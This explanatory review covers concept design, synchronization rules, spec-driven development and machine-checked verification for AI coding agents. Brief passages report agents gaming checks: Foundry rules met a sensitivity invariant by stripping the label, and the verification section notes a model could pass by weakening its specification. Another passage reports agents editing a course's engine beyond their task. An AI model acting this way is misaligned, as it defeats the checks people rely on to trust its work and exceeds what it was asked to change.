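Most RealWorld implementations divide their code into a routing layer that interprets web addresses and requests, a controller layer that applies the application's logic, and a model layer that stores the data. Each layer has a separate file for each kind of entity, such as users, articles, comments and tags. This layout comes with design rules, many unwritten. The article router should call only the article controller, which should use only the article model, and only models should access the database.

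All three public implementations that Meng and Jackson examined broke these rules, partly because, as noted earlier, their article code used user or tag data. In one, controllers also bypassed the model layer to reach the database, and an article router called the comment controller.

Favourites show how this happens. Jackson (2026), in *modular & legible software for AI (& human) coders*, traces what one of these programs does when a reader marks an article as a favourite:

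1. The article controller loads the reader and the article from the database.
2. The user model adds the article to the reader's list of favourites.
3. The article model counts the users who have the article on their lists and saves the total.

The user model also contains three disabled lines that would have updated the article's total. In *Beyond Objects*, Jackson (2026) takes these lines as evidence that the developer struggled to decide where the feature belonged. A favourite connects a reader with an article, so it doesn't clearly belong to either one.

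Jackson calls it fragmentation when one feature is spread over several modules. The opposite fault, conflation, puts several features in one module, as when a single user class holds passwords, phone numbers for notifications and display names. Both faults make an agent's work riskier. To let readers favourite comments as well, the agent would have to find and change code in several files, and its edits to the user file could break login.

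Three programs out of more than a hundred show that fragmentation occurs even in code meant to demonstrate good practice, but not how common it is or how many faults it causes.

### What a concept contains

A concept is an independent service that delivers one function a user would recognize, such as commenting or logging in with a password. Its specification has four main parts, shown here for the Password concept:

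- **Purpose:** the reason for having the concept, in this case to authenticate users.
- **State:** the data it stores. Password links each user to a scrambled version of their password and to a value that went into the scrambling.
- **Actions:** the operations it offers and their possible results. "Set" stores a password, or returns an error if the password doesn't meet the requirements. "Check" compares a password with the stored one. "Validate" tests whether a password meets the requirements without storing it.
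- **Operational principle:** a typical scenario that shows how the concept fulfils its purpose. After a user sets the password "secret", checking "secret" succeeds and checking "wrong" fails.

The Password concept refers to each user only by an identifier, a unique code, so it would work just as well for a bank's customers. A separate User concept stores names and email addresses, and a Profile concept stores biographies and pictures. All three attach their data to the same identifier. Similarly, the Comment concept attaches comments to identifiers that could stand for posts, products or newspaper articles, so the blog can gain comments without changing the code for posts.

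To keep concepts independent, Meng and Jackson forbid a concept to call another's actions, read another's data or refer to another in its own data definitions. Only synchronizations may connect concepts. One special concept, Web, receives requests from browsers, and every chain of actions starts there.

### When, where and then

A synchronization is a rule with three parts. The *when* part lists actions that must have finished, the *where* part looks up data and sets conditions, and the *then* part names the actions to start. In plain English, the rule that begins registration is:

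**when** a request to register arrives with a username and an email address

**where** ?user is a newly created identifier

**then** User registers ?user under that username and email address

A rule includes only the details it needs, so this one leaves out the password in the same request. Meng and Jackson give five more rules for the rest of registration. The login token in the table is a code that the browser sends with later requests to show that the user has logged in.

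| Rule | When | Then |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | A request to register arrives | User registers the new user |
| NewPassword | The request includes a password, and User has registered the user | Password sets the password |
| DefaultProfile | User has registered the user | Profile creates a blank profile |
| NewUserToken | User has registered the user | The token concept creates a login token |
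| RegistrationError | User returns an error | Web replies with the error |
| RegistrationResponse | The user, profile, password and token all exist | Web replies with the user's details |

The *where* part can return many results, and the *then* part runs once for each. Jackson and Meng (2026), in *synchronization coordinating concepts*, apply this to deleting posts. One rule finds all the comments on a deleted post and deletes each one. Another notifies the author of each deleted comment. An owner who wants to keep posts with comments can instead use a rule that deletes a post on request only if it has none.

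The stricter rule has to replace the old one. Rules can start actions but can't block them, so if the agent adds the stricter rule without removing the old one, posts with comments will still disappear.

### How the engine carries out the rules

A program called the synchronization engine applies the rules. For each request, it works as follows:

1. Web records the browser's request as a completed action, with a flow token that will label everything the request leads to.
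2. The engine finds rules whose *when* part matches completed actions with the same token, and runs their *where* queries.
3. For each result, the engine records a new action for some concept to perform and gives it the same token. It also stores a link from each triggering action to the new one, labelled with the name of the rule.
4. The concept performs the action, updates its data and records the outcome, which may be an error. If that outcome matches further rules, the process continues from step 2.

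The flow token keeps simultaneous requests apart. NewPassword needs both a request that contains a password and a completed registration. If the engine ignored tokens and Ana and Ben registered at the same moment, it could give Ana's account Ben's password.

The links prevent a rule from firing twice on the same action. Before applying a rule, the engine checks whether the completed action already has an outgoing link with that rule's name. After a crash, it can therefore go through all the old records again and resume where it stopped. But an action can still be repeated, because in the published implementation a concept performs any action that has no recorded outcome. If the server crashed after a concept sent an email but before it recorded the outcome, the concept would send the email again.

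The links also provide a history that someone can query to find out why a comment vanished. They can trace its deletion back to the deletion of the post and then to the original request, and see the name of the rule responsible at each step. Conventional programs can keep logs too, but a programmer has to decide what to record, and log entries often don't correspond to anything a user did.

### What a concept can guarantee alone

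The rules determine when a concept's actions happen, but not what those actions do. If the code for Password is correct, a password check succeeds only with the password the user set, whatever other concepts the application contains. Similarly, the code for User is enough to ensure that no two users share a name.

Requirements that involve several concepts depend on the synchronization rules. For example, the rules must ensure that only a post's author can delete it, that deleting a post also deletes its comments, and that every registered user has a password.

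This division would prevent only some of the blog regressions described earlier. For example, someone who took an abandoned username would no longer gain control of the previous holder's comments, because comments would refer to authors by permanent identifiers.

The profile page's ten-post limit wouldn't affect account closure either. Concepts have no shared functions for fetching data, so each rule makes its own query.

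The design might not have stopped the search page from showing unfinished drafts. If the agent made drafts a separate concept and created a post only on publication, the search would never find drafts. But if it added a draft marker to the Post concept, the search rule would have to check the marker, and nothing would force the agent to add that check.

### Information hiding, microservices and mediators

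Under Parnas's principle of information hiding, modules may call one another as long as they rely only on each other's interfaces. Concepts are stricter because they don't rely on each other at all, even through interfaces. But they also hide less, because rules can query every concept's data directly. Meng and Jackson chose this so that designers don't have to predict every query an application will need. But renaming an item of data in the Post concept can break any rule that reads it. Some coupling has moved from the modules into the rules, where it is easier to find.

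Parnas also proposed in 1979 that module A should use module B only if this makes A simpler and no useful version of the program would contain A without B. Jackson argues that common programming habits produce dependencies in the wrong direction, using the example of restaurants and their reviews. Similarly, the code for blog posts often depends on the code for comments because the page for a post also displays its comments. By Parnas's test it shouldn't, since a blog without comments is still useful.

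Concepts also resemble microservices, which are small services that run separately and each do a narrow job. Unlike concepts, microservices can call one another. Jackson cites the British bank Monzo, which had more than 1,500 services with 9,300 dependencies among them.

The closest predecessor of synchronizations is the mediator, which Kevin Sullivan and David Notkin described in 1992. A mediator responds to events in one module by calling functions in another, so neither module has to refer to the other. Modules connected by mediators have separate events and functions, whereas a concept has only actions, which serve as both. In MIT EECS's *MIT researchers propose a new model for legible, modular software*, Sullivan called Meng and Jackson's work "a new and important direction". He was not involved in the research, though Meng and Jackson thank him for discussions about it.

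### Two versions of the blogging application

Meng and Jackson first wrote the server side of RealWorld's blogging application by hand, and it passed the benchmark's standard tests. They then had a language model generate a second version. For each concept, the model wrote a specification from a brief prompt and then code from the specification. Its context included no other part of the program. Almost all of these steps succeeded on the first attempt.

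The model sometimes added features nobody had requested. For example, when given the prompt "Create a Password concept", it wrote a specification that included a procedure for resetting forgotten passwords. Meng and Jackson preferred to handle resets by connecting Password to another concept, so they deleted two actions and one item of data from the specification. The model then generated working code from what was left. They found that editing a specification this way was more reliable than prompting for changes to the code.

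Generating the rules took more work. The model's context contained the concepts' specifications but none of their code. The prompts consisted of fairly vague requests for typical rules, a few hints about special cases, and the response formats that RealWorld requires. The standard tests then revealed errors that pointed to missing rules. Manual testing revealed more, including the lack of a check that the person deleting a comment was its author.

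Jackson suggests that concepts are easier to generate than rules because concepts are familiar and generic, while rules are specific to the application. RealWorld's response formats also make the rules harder to generate. For example, its reply to a request for an article combines data from the Article, User, Profile, Tag and Favorite concepts. If familiarity explains why models generate concepts well, they may do less well on a concept that few programs contain.

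One of Meng and Jackson's proposals for the future is to build catalogues of reviewed or even formally verified concepts that developers could reuse. Catalogues would save models the work of writing concepts, which they already do well, but would leave them the harder job of writing the synchronization rules.

Keeping concepts independent doesn't prevent faults like the missing check on comment deletion. The Comment concept can meet its own specification and still delete a comment at anyone's request, because checking who is asking is left to the rules. Someone who read the few rules that delete comments could see that none of them mentioned the author. The blog's owner doesn't read code, so a test or a second agent would have to find the omission.

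The case study shows that the design can work for one small application, built by the people who invented the design. Meng and Jackson don't report how many attempts failed, and they say they haven't yet systematically compared their version with conventional ones. They also didn't test the design by having an agent add a long series of features, which is how SlopCodeBench and BOBA-Bench measure decline, so the study provides no direct evidence on whether the design slows that decline.

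Meng and Jackson also report two weaknesses in the design itself. First, they found a whole sequence of actions harder to understand at a glance because each request involves many small rules. Registration alone needs at least six, so some of the fragmentation that concepts remove has reappeared among the rules. Second, in references between concepts, identifiers for users, posts and comments all look alike, and standard database tools can't check in advance that a program uses them consistently. If a rule passed a post's identifier where a user's belonged, the mistake might not show until the program ran.

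### The half-registered user

The six registration rules contain a fault. Suppose that Ana tries to register and chooses a password that is too short:

1. Registration creates a user with Ana's name and email address.
2. DefaultProfile creates a profile for her and NewUserToken creates a login token, since both rules require only that the user exists.
3. NewPassword tries to set the password, but the Password concept rejects it.
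4. RegistrationResponse doesn't fire, because it requires a password.
5. Ana tries again with a longer password. User returns an error because her name and email address are already taken.

Ana now has an account with no password and can't register again with the same details. Every concept followed its specification. The mistake was to create the user before checking the password.

To diagnose the fault, Meng and Jackson looked up the failed request in the engine's history and found the chain of actions and the names of the rules behind it. They gave a language model only those rules and a short description of the symptom. The model identified the cause and proposed a repair. In the repair, a new rule sends the password to Password's "validate" action as soon as the request arrives, and the altered Registration rule creates the user only if validation succeeds. Another new rule replies with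 an error if validation fails.

The repair therefore added two rules and changed one, and the rules for profiles, tokens and successful replies kept working without changes. The design is meant to allow small changes like this one, made with little context. But this is a single example that the designers selected, and the same model might have fixed a conventional version just as easily.

The repair doesn't prevent every half-finished registration. If setting the password failed after validation for some other reason, such as a database fault, the new user would still have no password. The new rules also don't help people like Ana, whose incomplete accounts already exist.

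### What dropping transactions changed

Jackson had proposed an earlier kind of synchronization in his 2021 book, *The Essence of Software*. According to Meng and Jackson, an action and everything it triggered formed a transaction, so if any of the actions failed, the program had to undo them all. Under that scheme, even with the actions in the same wrong order, the rejected password would have undone the creation of Ana's user, profile and token, and she could have tried again.

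Dropping transactions made this fault possible, but separating the concepts contributed too. A conventional program that keeps the username and password in one record can save both in a single step, so the user never exists without a password. Dividing the user's data between concepts meant saving it in separate steps, and without a transaction, a failure between those steps could leave the user permanently without a password.

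Meng and Jackson made the change partly because the old scheme had to hold back notifications until the whole transaction had succeeded, since a program can't take back an email. The old rules were also hard to extend to several triggering actions, or to sets such as all the comments on a post. Jackson adds that designers found the scheme hard to understand. It treated a failed request as if it had never happened, which left no simple way to log it.

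However, the old scheme also let a rule act as a veto, because a failed action cancelled whatever had triggered it. A single rule requiring authentication could cover every deletion of a post, however it started. Under the new scheme, each rule that starts a deletion needs its own condition or must follow an action that has already made the check. An agent that adds a new way to delete posts can omit the check.

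The new scheme passes the responsibility for handling partial failures to whoever writes the rules, though Meng and Jackson write that it "eliminates the need for transactional semantics" and point out that rules can respond to errors. A rule could delete the user when Password rejects the password, but the User concept they print has no action for deleting users, and other rules would have to remove the profile and the token. For every chain of actions that could fail halfway, the agent has to either check for the failure in advance or write rules to undo the earlier steps.

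### A software course that used the design

The largest trial so far took place in a software design course at MIT in autumn 2025. *Making Software Meaningful* (Meng, Namazov and colleagues, 2026) reports that students completed about 80 individual and 20 team projects using a small engine written in TypeScript. Jackson says the students had no web development experience and learned concept design in two weeks.

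The students generated the code for each concept with a single call to a model. Meng and colleagues call this step highly reliable but give no success rate. In several of their experiments, generating one concept cost less than $0.09 when the context contained only the necessary documents, compared with more than $3 when a commercial coding agent generated it. But the two methods involve different work. An agent typically explores the project, runs its code and corrects mistakes, while a student who makes a single call has to select the context beforehand and test the result afterwards.

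Some students let commercial agents work on their whole projects, and the agents sometimes changed the engine as a shortcut to some feature. Meng and colleagues found none of these changes justified, and say that a concept could always do the same job more simply. The changes were easy to detect because new features should affect only two folders, one for concepts and one for rules. A vibe coder wouldn't check which folders had changed, so this restriction would help only if something enforced it automatically.

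Beginners in the course built working applications this way. No comparison group built the same applications conventionally, so the course can't show whether the students' programs had fewer regressions or were easier to extend. In *Beyond Objects*, Jackson also mentions positive experience in industry but gives no measurements.

### Automatic checks on the rules

The synchronization rules need the most checking because requirements that span several concepts depend on them. *Verified LLM-Driven Synthesis for Concept Design* (Cunha, 2026) gives the rules a precise mathematical meaning and presents Foundry, a tool that checks them against invariants, which are conditions that must hold whenever the application has finished reacting to an action. With its usual settings, Foundry searches sequences of up to ten steps with at most three items of each type, so it can't rule out faults that need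 a longer sequence or more items.

One of Cunha's three test applications sets aside messages that a system has failed to process. People often copy such messages to less secure storage, so the invariant is that none of them may be labeled "sensitive". GPT-5.5 wrote rules for each application three times, given only the invariants. Seven of the nine first attempts passed the check. The other two broke an invariant, and the model corrected them after one round of feedback.

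A design could pass the check without being sensible. In two of the three runs for the message application, the rules satisfied the invariant by removing the "sensitive" label. In the other run, they blocked anyone from adding the label to a message already set aside. Either way, sensitive data could stay in the wrong place without a label. For each of the other two applications, the three runs produced three different but plausible designs.

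Explicit rules therefore don't remove the variation between runs. If the blog's owner asked only that no comment remain after its post is deleted, one run might satisfy that invariant by deleting the comments along with the post, and another by refusing to delete any post with comments.

People find the rules difficult too. Cunha also wrote rules by hand for twelve designs, four per application, and got them right on the first attempt for only three designs. Each design needed two to eleven rules. This supports Meng and Jackson's observation that the combined effect of many small rules is hard to see, even for a specialist.

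Foundry lets users show which design they want through scenarios, which are short sequences of actions marked as acceptable or unacceptable. Unlike a prompt, scenarios can be checked automatically by the tool. With a minimal set of scenarios, GPT-5.5 produced the intended design in all three runs for ten of the twelve designs, compared with eight when it had a written description instead. After one revision where needed, it did so for all twelve with scenarios and eleven with descriptions. In a test with one run per design, Claude Fable 5 got all twelve right from the original scenarios.

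The two designs that needed more scenarios failed because the model followed the examples too literally. For instance, when an example had two messages set aside, it wrote a rule that applied only to exactly two. Cunha wrote the applications, prompts and scenarios alone and judged by hand whether each result matched the intended design, so the small difference between the methods is weak evidence that scenarios are better.

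A design that passes Foundry's check could still fail on Meng and Jackson's 2025 engine. In Cunha's model, a rule can respond to an action with an error, and the implementation must then stop the action before it takes effect. Meng and Jackson's engine applies rules only after an action has finished. Suppose the original registration rules are checked against the invariant that every registered user has a password. The check allows a violation while an action is outstanding, and if Password can never accept Ana's password, that action stays outstanding forever. The faulty rules could therefore pass. They would be safe on an engine that refused the whole registration, as a transaction would, but Meng and Jackson's engine would already have created the user.

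The check also slows down quickly as its limits are raised. With the usual limits, it took less than a minute for every design. When Cunha allowed four items of each type instead of three, the time for the slowest design rose from 35 seconds to more than 12 minutes. Each of these applications combined only two concepts, while Meng and Jackson's version of the blog has at least eight.

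## Written specifications and contracts for each part

Meng and Jackson's design gives each concept a written specification, but an agent can work from a specification no matter how the program is organized. In specification-driven development, the agent first writes down what a feature must do, then writes code only after a person has corrected and approved the text. The practice has spread quickly. *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports 470,795 specification files in 73,030 public GitHub projects in July 2026, with 92% of the files dating from that year. One service that generates whole applications accounts for 13,749 of the projects, so fewer people have chosen to work this way than the total suggests.

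### Requirements, design, tasks and code

GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro, two of the most widely used tools, follow nearly the same sequence. If the blog's owner asked either of them to "let users delete their posts", the work would go roughly like this:

1. **Requirements.** The agent expands the request into a list of behaviours. Kiro's *Feature Specs* gives the pattern "WHEN [condition/event] THE SYSTEM SHALL [expected behavior]". One line might be "WHEN an author confirms deletion THE SYSTEM SHALL remove the post and its comments".
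2. **Design.** The agent describes how it will build the feature, including which database tables it will use and where the server will check who is asking.
3. **Task list.** The agent divides the work into pieces that it can build and test separately, such as adding the check on the author.
4. **Code.** The agent carries out the tasks, and the person reviews each change.

In GitHub's *Spec-driven development with AI*, the person checks each document for omissions and unusual cases before the agent starts the next one. Microsoft's *Examine the GitHub Spec Kit* describes a Spec Kit command that makes the agent ask about gaps in the specification and add the answers. For bug fixes, Kiro replaces the requirements with a description of the current behaviour, the expected behaviour and, to guard against regressions, the behaviour that must stay the same.

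Not all of the tools enforce these approvals. Kiro normally stops for approval between phases, but its Quick Spec option asks some questions at the start and then produces all three documents without stopping. Spec Kit relies on the user to start each step. Approval also takes skill. A report on a university course, *Practical Implementation Report on Introducing Spec-Driven Development Using AI Agents* (2026), points out that the method demands more expertise than vibe coding because developers have to understand the documents. The blog's owner could judge a requirement about who may delete a post, but probably not a database design.

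### How long a specification lasts

Böckeler (2025), in *Understanding Spec-Driven-Development*, distinguishes three ways of using a specification:

- **Spec-first:** the agent uses the specification for one change, and nobody maintains it afterwards.
- **Spec-anchored:** people and agents keep the specification and update it whenever the feature changes.
- **Spec-as-source:** people edit only the specification, and the tool regenerates the code from it.

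A spec-first document can reduce variation between runs because it settles choices that the request left open. It does little to prevent regressions months later. For that, the agent needs a current record of what the program should do. GPT-5.6 had no such record when it redesigned its own decorators in BOBA-Bench. Microsoft's *Diving Into Spec-Driven Development With GitHub Spec Kit* (2025) argues that without one, the code becomes the "de-facto specification".

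When Böckeler tried Kiro and Spec Kit in September 2025, both seemed to be spec-first. By October 2026, according to Agarwal and colleagues, Kiro's documentation prescribed one continuously updated specification per feature, while Spec Kit left the choice to the team. To update a specification according to Kiro's *Best practices*, the user changes the requirements, has Kiro revise the design, and then has it update the tasks.

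Böckeler also tried an early version of Tessl, which was exploring the spec-as-source approach. The tool generated one code file from each specification and marked it with a warning against editing. When she generated code several times from the same specification, the results differed, but making the specification more precise made them more repeatable.

Each time an agent regenerates the code, it can change any behaviour that the specification leaves open, even if nobody has edited the specification. This is a serious problem for a program that people already use. GitHub presents regeneration as an advantage because the user can change course by updating the specification and letting the agent do the rest, but this is safe only for behaviour that the specification or a test covers.

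### A contract for deleting a post

A contract is a more exact specification of a single operation. Bertrand Meyer developed the method, called Design by Contract, long before language models. A contract can contain three kinds of condition:

- A **precondition** must hold before the operation runs.
- A **postcondition** must hold after it finishes successfully.
- An **invariant** must hold throughout the life of the program or component.

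For the blog, let *posts* and *comments* be the sets of posts and comments before a deletion, and let posts′ and comments′ be the same sets afterwards. If user u asks to delete post p, the contract is:

Precondition: p ∈ posts and author(p) = u

Postcondition: posts′ = posts \ {p}

comments′ = comments \ {c : post(c) = p}

all other data′ = all other data

Invariant: post(c) ∈ posts for every c ∈ comments

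The caller can delete a post only if the post exists and the caller is its author. Deletion removes the post and its comments and changes nothing else. Every comment must always belong to an existing post.

The contract states that only the author can delete a post and that its comments are removed with it, which settles two of the three questions the original request left open. It also forbids side effects, such as deleting the author's other posts.

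Contracts on other operations could prevent some of the regressions described earlier. Suppose the function that fetches a user's posts had the postcondition that it returns all of them. Limiting it to ten posts for the profile page would break the contract, so an agent that read the contract would have a reason to write a separate function.

The third question, whether deletion is final, remains open until someone defines *posts*. If the word means the posts that readers can see, the program may keep a hidden copy. If it means everything in the database, it may not. The contract has other gaps:

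- **Refusals.** It doesn't cover what happens if the caller is not the author. In Design by Contract, the caller is responsible for meeting the precondition, but anyone can send a request to a public website. The blog needs a further rule that the server refuses such requests and changes nothing.
- **Related data.** Read strictly, "all other data" prevents the program from logging the deletion or removing the post from readers' lists of favourites. Those lists would then contain a post that no longer exists.
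- **Identity.** The contract assumes that the server knows who u is. A faulty login could let a stranger meet the precondition.
- **Timing.** A reader might submit a comment while the deletion is in progress. The invariant forbids a leftover comment, but the contract doesn't determine whether the program should reject the comment or delete it too.

### Automatic checks for ambiguity

Software can find some of these gaps. Kiro's *Requirements analysis* gives a similar example, in which the owner of a property deletes it from a website. One of the five original requirements was to remove the record, while another was to keep it for audits. None covered a property that didn't exist or had active leases, or a user who cancelled the deletion. After the first stage of the analysis, the contradiction was gone and there were eight requirements.

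In the next stage, a language model translates each requirement into formal logic several times. A logic solver, a program that tests whether statements can all be true together, then groups the translations that mean the same thing. If the translations reflect two different readings, Kiro prompts the user to choose one, such as erasing the record or hiding it. The solver also checks for conflicting requirements and situations that no requirement covers.

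This makes use of the model's variation between runs, but it can't detect a misreading that the model makes every time. If every translation of "users can delete posts" lets any user delete any post, Kiro reports no ambiguity. Kiro also acknowledges that the solver can report problems that could never occur, because people rarely write down obvious facts, such as that nobody can cancel an order before placing it.

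### VibeContract

Wang (2026), in *VibeContract*, proposes adding contracts to vibe coding in four steps:

1. A model splits the request into tasks.
2. The model writes a contract for each task, and a developer checks it.
3. The model writes code that follows the contracts.
4. The contracts guide the tests, and any violations go back to the model for correction.

Wang illustrates the idea with a cash machine. Given the prompt "Build an ATM Java project for me", GPT-5.2 Instant wrote code that allowed accounts with negative balances or empty account numbers. Wang then asked the model to generate contracts for the code that creates an account, and the model produced four preconditions and four postconditions. The rewritten code rejected empty account numbers, PINs outside the range 0 to 9999, and balances that were negative, infinite or not numbers.

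The paper offers no evaluation beyond this example, and Wang calls it a vision paper. The example covers creating an account but not withdrawals, where an invariant on the balance would matter more. It shows no results from the testing step. Wang didn't try a simpler remedy, such as asking the model to reject invalid input, which might have worked just as well.

One of the preconditions is also wrong. It requires this.balance, the balance stored in the account, to be at least zero, when it should refer to the balance the caller supplied. In Java, the stored balance is zero until the program sets it, so the condition always holds. The generated code checked the right value, so the mistake did no harm. But Wang reports manually verifying every contract and finding them all correct. If an expert can miss an error in a list of eight conditions, the blog's owner could easily miss one too.

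### Comparisons with and without specifications

The most direct measurement comes from *Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026), which gave an agent 32 feature requests for five open-source projects. In one setup, the agent started coding immediately. In another, it first used Spec Kit to write a specification, a plan and a task list. Two further setups added automatic checks that looked up relevant facts about the project before each phase and examined the result afterwards. The agent ran on MiniMax-M2.5, and Claude Opus 4.6 rated its work from 1 to 5 for completeness, correctness, style and maintainability.

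| Setup | Average quality | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Straight to code | 3.46 | 14.4 minutes |
| Straight to code, with checks | 3.50 | 15.5 minutes |
| Documents first | 3.51 | 24.0 minutes |
| Documents first, with checks | 3.66 | 37.2 minutes |

Writing the documents raised the score by only 0.05 points. The score rose in three projects and fell in two. The time comparison is rough because the setups with documents had a longer time limit and the averages include only completed runs.

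The scores may not be reliable. Taghavi and Bhavani also asked people to compare finished work from the two setups that used documents, without telling them which was which. Over six tasks, people preferred the version without checks 19 times and the version with checks 8 times, and called 33 comparisons a tie. The model's scores were 0.15 points higher for the version with checks, so a difference of 0.05 means very little.

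More importantly, the system approved every plan automatically and nobody read the documents, so each specification contained only what the agent had worked out from the same short request and the existing code. This resembles the blog's owner clicking "approve" without reading, so the experiment doesn't test the method GitHub recommends, in which a person corrects each document.

Other experiments varied the information in the request. Kiro cites work by Larbi and colleagues (2025), who made clear programming tasks ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. Success on the first try fell by 20% to 40%. Kiro also cites Yang and colleagues (2025), who found that prompts with missing requirements were about twice as likely to give worse results after the model or wording changed. Both studies used older models. Together with Taghavi and Bhavani's result, these studies suggest that a specification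 helps mainly when it adds information the agent didn't have.

Reports from practice are consistent with this but don't prove it. Most of the 21 practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed thought that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this effect from improvements in the models. One team reported on Reddit that specification-driven runs took about twice as long and used two to three times as many tokens, and concluded, "We couldn't prove it improved the code". *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes an uncontrolled four-month trial of Spec Kit with 14 engineers.

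Agarwal and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit of a specification may come from making people work out what they want before the agent starts. They propose testing this by comparing three conditions: the agent receives a specification, a person writes one but withholds it from the agent, or there is no specification.

### Documents that people don't read

When Böckeler asked Kiro to fix a small bug, it produced four user stories with a total of 16 acceptance criteria. Spec Kit gave her so many repetitive files that she would have preferred to review the code. In *Putting Spec Kit Through Its Paces* (2025), an account of rebuilding one feature of a hobby application, Scott Logic complains of "a sea of markdown documents". GitHub itself concedes that "reading walls of text can be tedious".

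Most of the tool users whom Agarwal and colleagues interviewed read specifications only in part or had other agents review them. In the 266 established projects they also studied, bots had written 68.5% of the comments attached to lines of specification files. People may have discussed the specifications elsewhere, so this figure doesn't show how carefully they read them.

Supporters reply that small jobs don't need the full procedure. Practitioners often skip it for bugs and minor changes, and Kiro now has a separate procedure for bug fixes. But a small change can break an old feature, as the ten-post limit did, and skipping the procedure leaves no record of the new behaviour.

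A better reply is that people need to read only the parts that express their intentions, above all the acceptance criteria. Most of the interviewees who set or checked these criteria, or reviewed the agent's tests, didn't mention verification as a difficulty. Agarwal and colleagues caution that this doesn't show the practice prevented any faults.

### Drift between specification and code

A specification and its code can conflict in two ways. Suppose the blog's specification requires users to log in again after 30 minutes. If the agent writes code that allows 60, the code doesn't follow the specification. If the owner later asks for 60 minutes and the agent changes only the code, the specification is out of date.

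Böckeler saw agents depart from their instructions even when the documents were thorough. In one case, Spec Kit had the agent research the existing code and write notes on it. The agent later mistook its descriptions of existing classes for plans and wrote the classes again. At other times, it took a general principle too far. GitHub's answer is to divide the work into small tasks so that a person can review each change against the plan. This helps only if someone reviews the changes, which a vibe coder by definition doesn't do.

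Outdated specifications are hard to measure. In the established projects, 81.5% of specification files had only one recorded commit, but many of those files describe a single finished change and don't need updating. The tool OpenSpec stores such records separately from specifications meant to stay current. Of the specifications meant to stay current, 47.4% had one recorded commit and 30.2% had at least three. A specification with one commit may still be accurate if the feature hasn't changed.

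Many specifications are likely to go out of date because they name things such as functions, files or library versions, which can change when an agent reorganizes the code, even if users see no difference. Agarwal and colleagues estimate that 77.6% of specifications include details of how to build the software, and three quarters of those name such things. The deletion contract would still apply after a reorganization because it describes only behaviour.

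An outdated contract can also cause a regression. Suppose the owner lets administrators delete abusive posts, but nobody updates the precondition that the caller must be the post's author. A later agent could mistake the administrators' delete button for a security flaw and remove it.

Tool makers have tried to automate the comparison between code and specification. OpenSpec has a command that checks new code against the specification for that change. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) proposes blocking changes that make the two disagree. But one tool maker told Agarwal and colleagues that a command of this kind worked only about half the time. Even a perfect check could show only that the code and the specification differ, and a person would still have to decide which is right.

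### One misunderstanding in the specification, code and tests

If an agent misreads a request, its specification can contain the same error, just as its tests can. For example, if the owner asks it to "let users remove comments", meaning their own comments, the agent may write a contract whose only precondition is that the caller is logged in. The code can then meet the contract and still let any logged-in user delete anyone's comment.

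Some of the practitioners insisted that an agent must not review its own work. A separate reviewer could catch code that departs from the contract, but here the code does exactly what the contract requires. A reviewer that sees only the contract cannot know what the owner meant, and one that also sees the request may misread it as the first agent did.

The strongest argument for written specifications is that they let a person find such a mistake without knowing how to program. The owner would miss it in a short trial, but can spot it if the agent shows them the sentence "Any logged-in user may delete any comment".

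## Machine-checked proofs of generated code

Even if the owner corrects that sentence to "Only the author of a comment may delete it", the agent's code might not follow it. A test can check that Ben cannot delete one of Ana's comments, but the code might still let him delete her comments on his own posts. Formal verification means proving by machine that code meets a mathematical specification for every input. A proof of the corrected rule would cover every user, every comment and every state of the blog's data that the specification allows.

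A function that takes two 32-bit numbers has 2⁶⁴ possible inputs, and a computer running a billion tests a second would need almost 600 years to try them all. A proof covers all of them at once, just as algebra shows that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² for all numbers without trying each one.

### The verification loop

Most systems that have language models write verified code use some version of this loop:

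1. A person or a model writes the specification in a formal language.
2. A model writes the code and any hints the checker needs, such as a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop.
3. The checker, an ordinary program that follows fixed rules of logic, accepts the result or returns an error for the part it couldn't prove.
4. The model revises the code or the hints and tries again. The specification has to stay fixed, or the model could succeed by weakening it.

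Much of the recent work uses Dafny, Verus or Lean. Dafny is a programming language with contracts built in, and Verus adds them to Rust. Both use a logic solver to fill in many proof steps. Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant. With Lean, the agent has to supply more of the proof, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. An error doesn't always mean the code is wrong, because the checker may just need another hint.

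### Two users with the same name

Suppose the owner asks the agent to let users change their names. In the Dafny-like code below, *nameOf* maps each user's ID to a name, and *Unique* is the invariant that no two users have the same name.

```
predicate Unique() {
  forall a, b :: a in nameOf && b in nameOf && a != b
    ==> nameOf[a] != nameOf[b]
}

method Rename(u: UserId, n: string)
  requires u in nameOf && Unique()
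  ensures  Unique()
{
  nameOf := nameOf[u := n];
}
```

The checker assumes the "requires" line and tries to prove the "ensures" line. Pairs of users that don't include *u* keep their old names, so their names still differ. For pairs that include *u*, the proof requires that the other user isn't already called *n*. Nothing in the code establishes this, so the checker rejects the method with an error that the postcondition may not hold. A test that renamed Ana to "anna" would have passed, because the fault appears only when someone picks a name already in use.

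The agent then puts a condition around the update:

```
if n !in nameOf.Values { nameOf := nameOf[u := n]; }
```

The checker accepts this version. If the name is free, no other user can have it, and if it is taken, nothing changes.

However, this contract would also accept a method that did nothing, or one that deleted every other user, since a blog with one user has no duplicate names. Two more lines rule these out:

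```
ensures n !in old(nameOf.Values) ==> nameOf == old(nameOf)[u := n]
ensures n in old(nameOf.Values)  ==> nameOf == old(nameOf)
```

Now a request for a free name must assign it to *u* and change nothing else, and a request for a taken name must change nothing. The contract still treats "Ana" and "ana" as different names, which may not be what the owner wants.

### A helper that works beside the agent

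The blog's owner couldn't write any of this. Mitchell and Shaaban (2025), in *Position*, propose a helper program called a side-car to do it during vibe coding. They argue that a user's requirements pile up over a long conversation and start to conflict, and that models follow the latest command at the expense of consistency. The side-car would turn the user's requests into formal specifications, explain them in plain language and let the user approve or reject each one. Whenever the code changed, it would check the important specifications and send the agent instructions for fixing any failure. In the blog, it might propose the unique-name rule when the owner first asks for registration, and catch the faulty update months later.

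Mitchell and Shaaban prefer this to tests written by a model for several reasons. Someone has to keep tests up to date and make sure they reflect what the user meant. Good coverage can take so many tests that they are harder to maintain than the program, and they can be slow to run. Even when nearly all of them pass, important kinds of bugs may remain. Mitchell and Shaaban acknowledge that specifications also need updating and can misstate what the user meant. The clearest advantage of a specification is that one line can cover cases that would otherwise need many tests.

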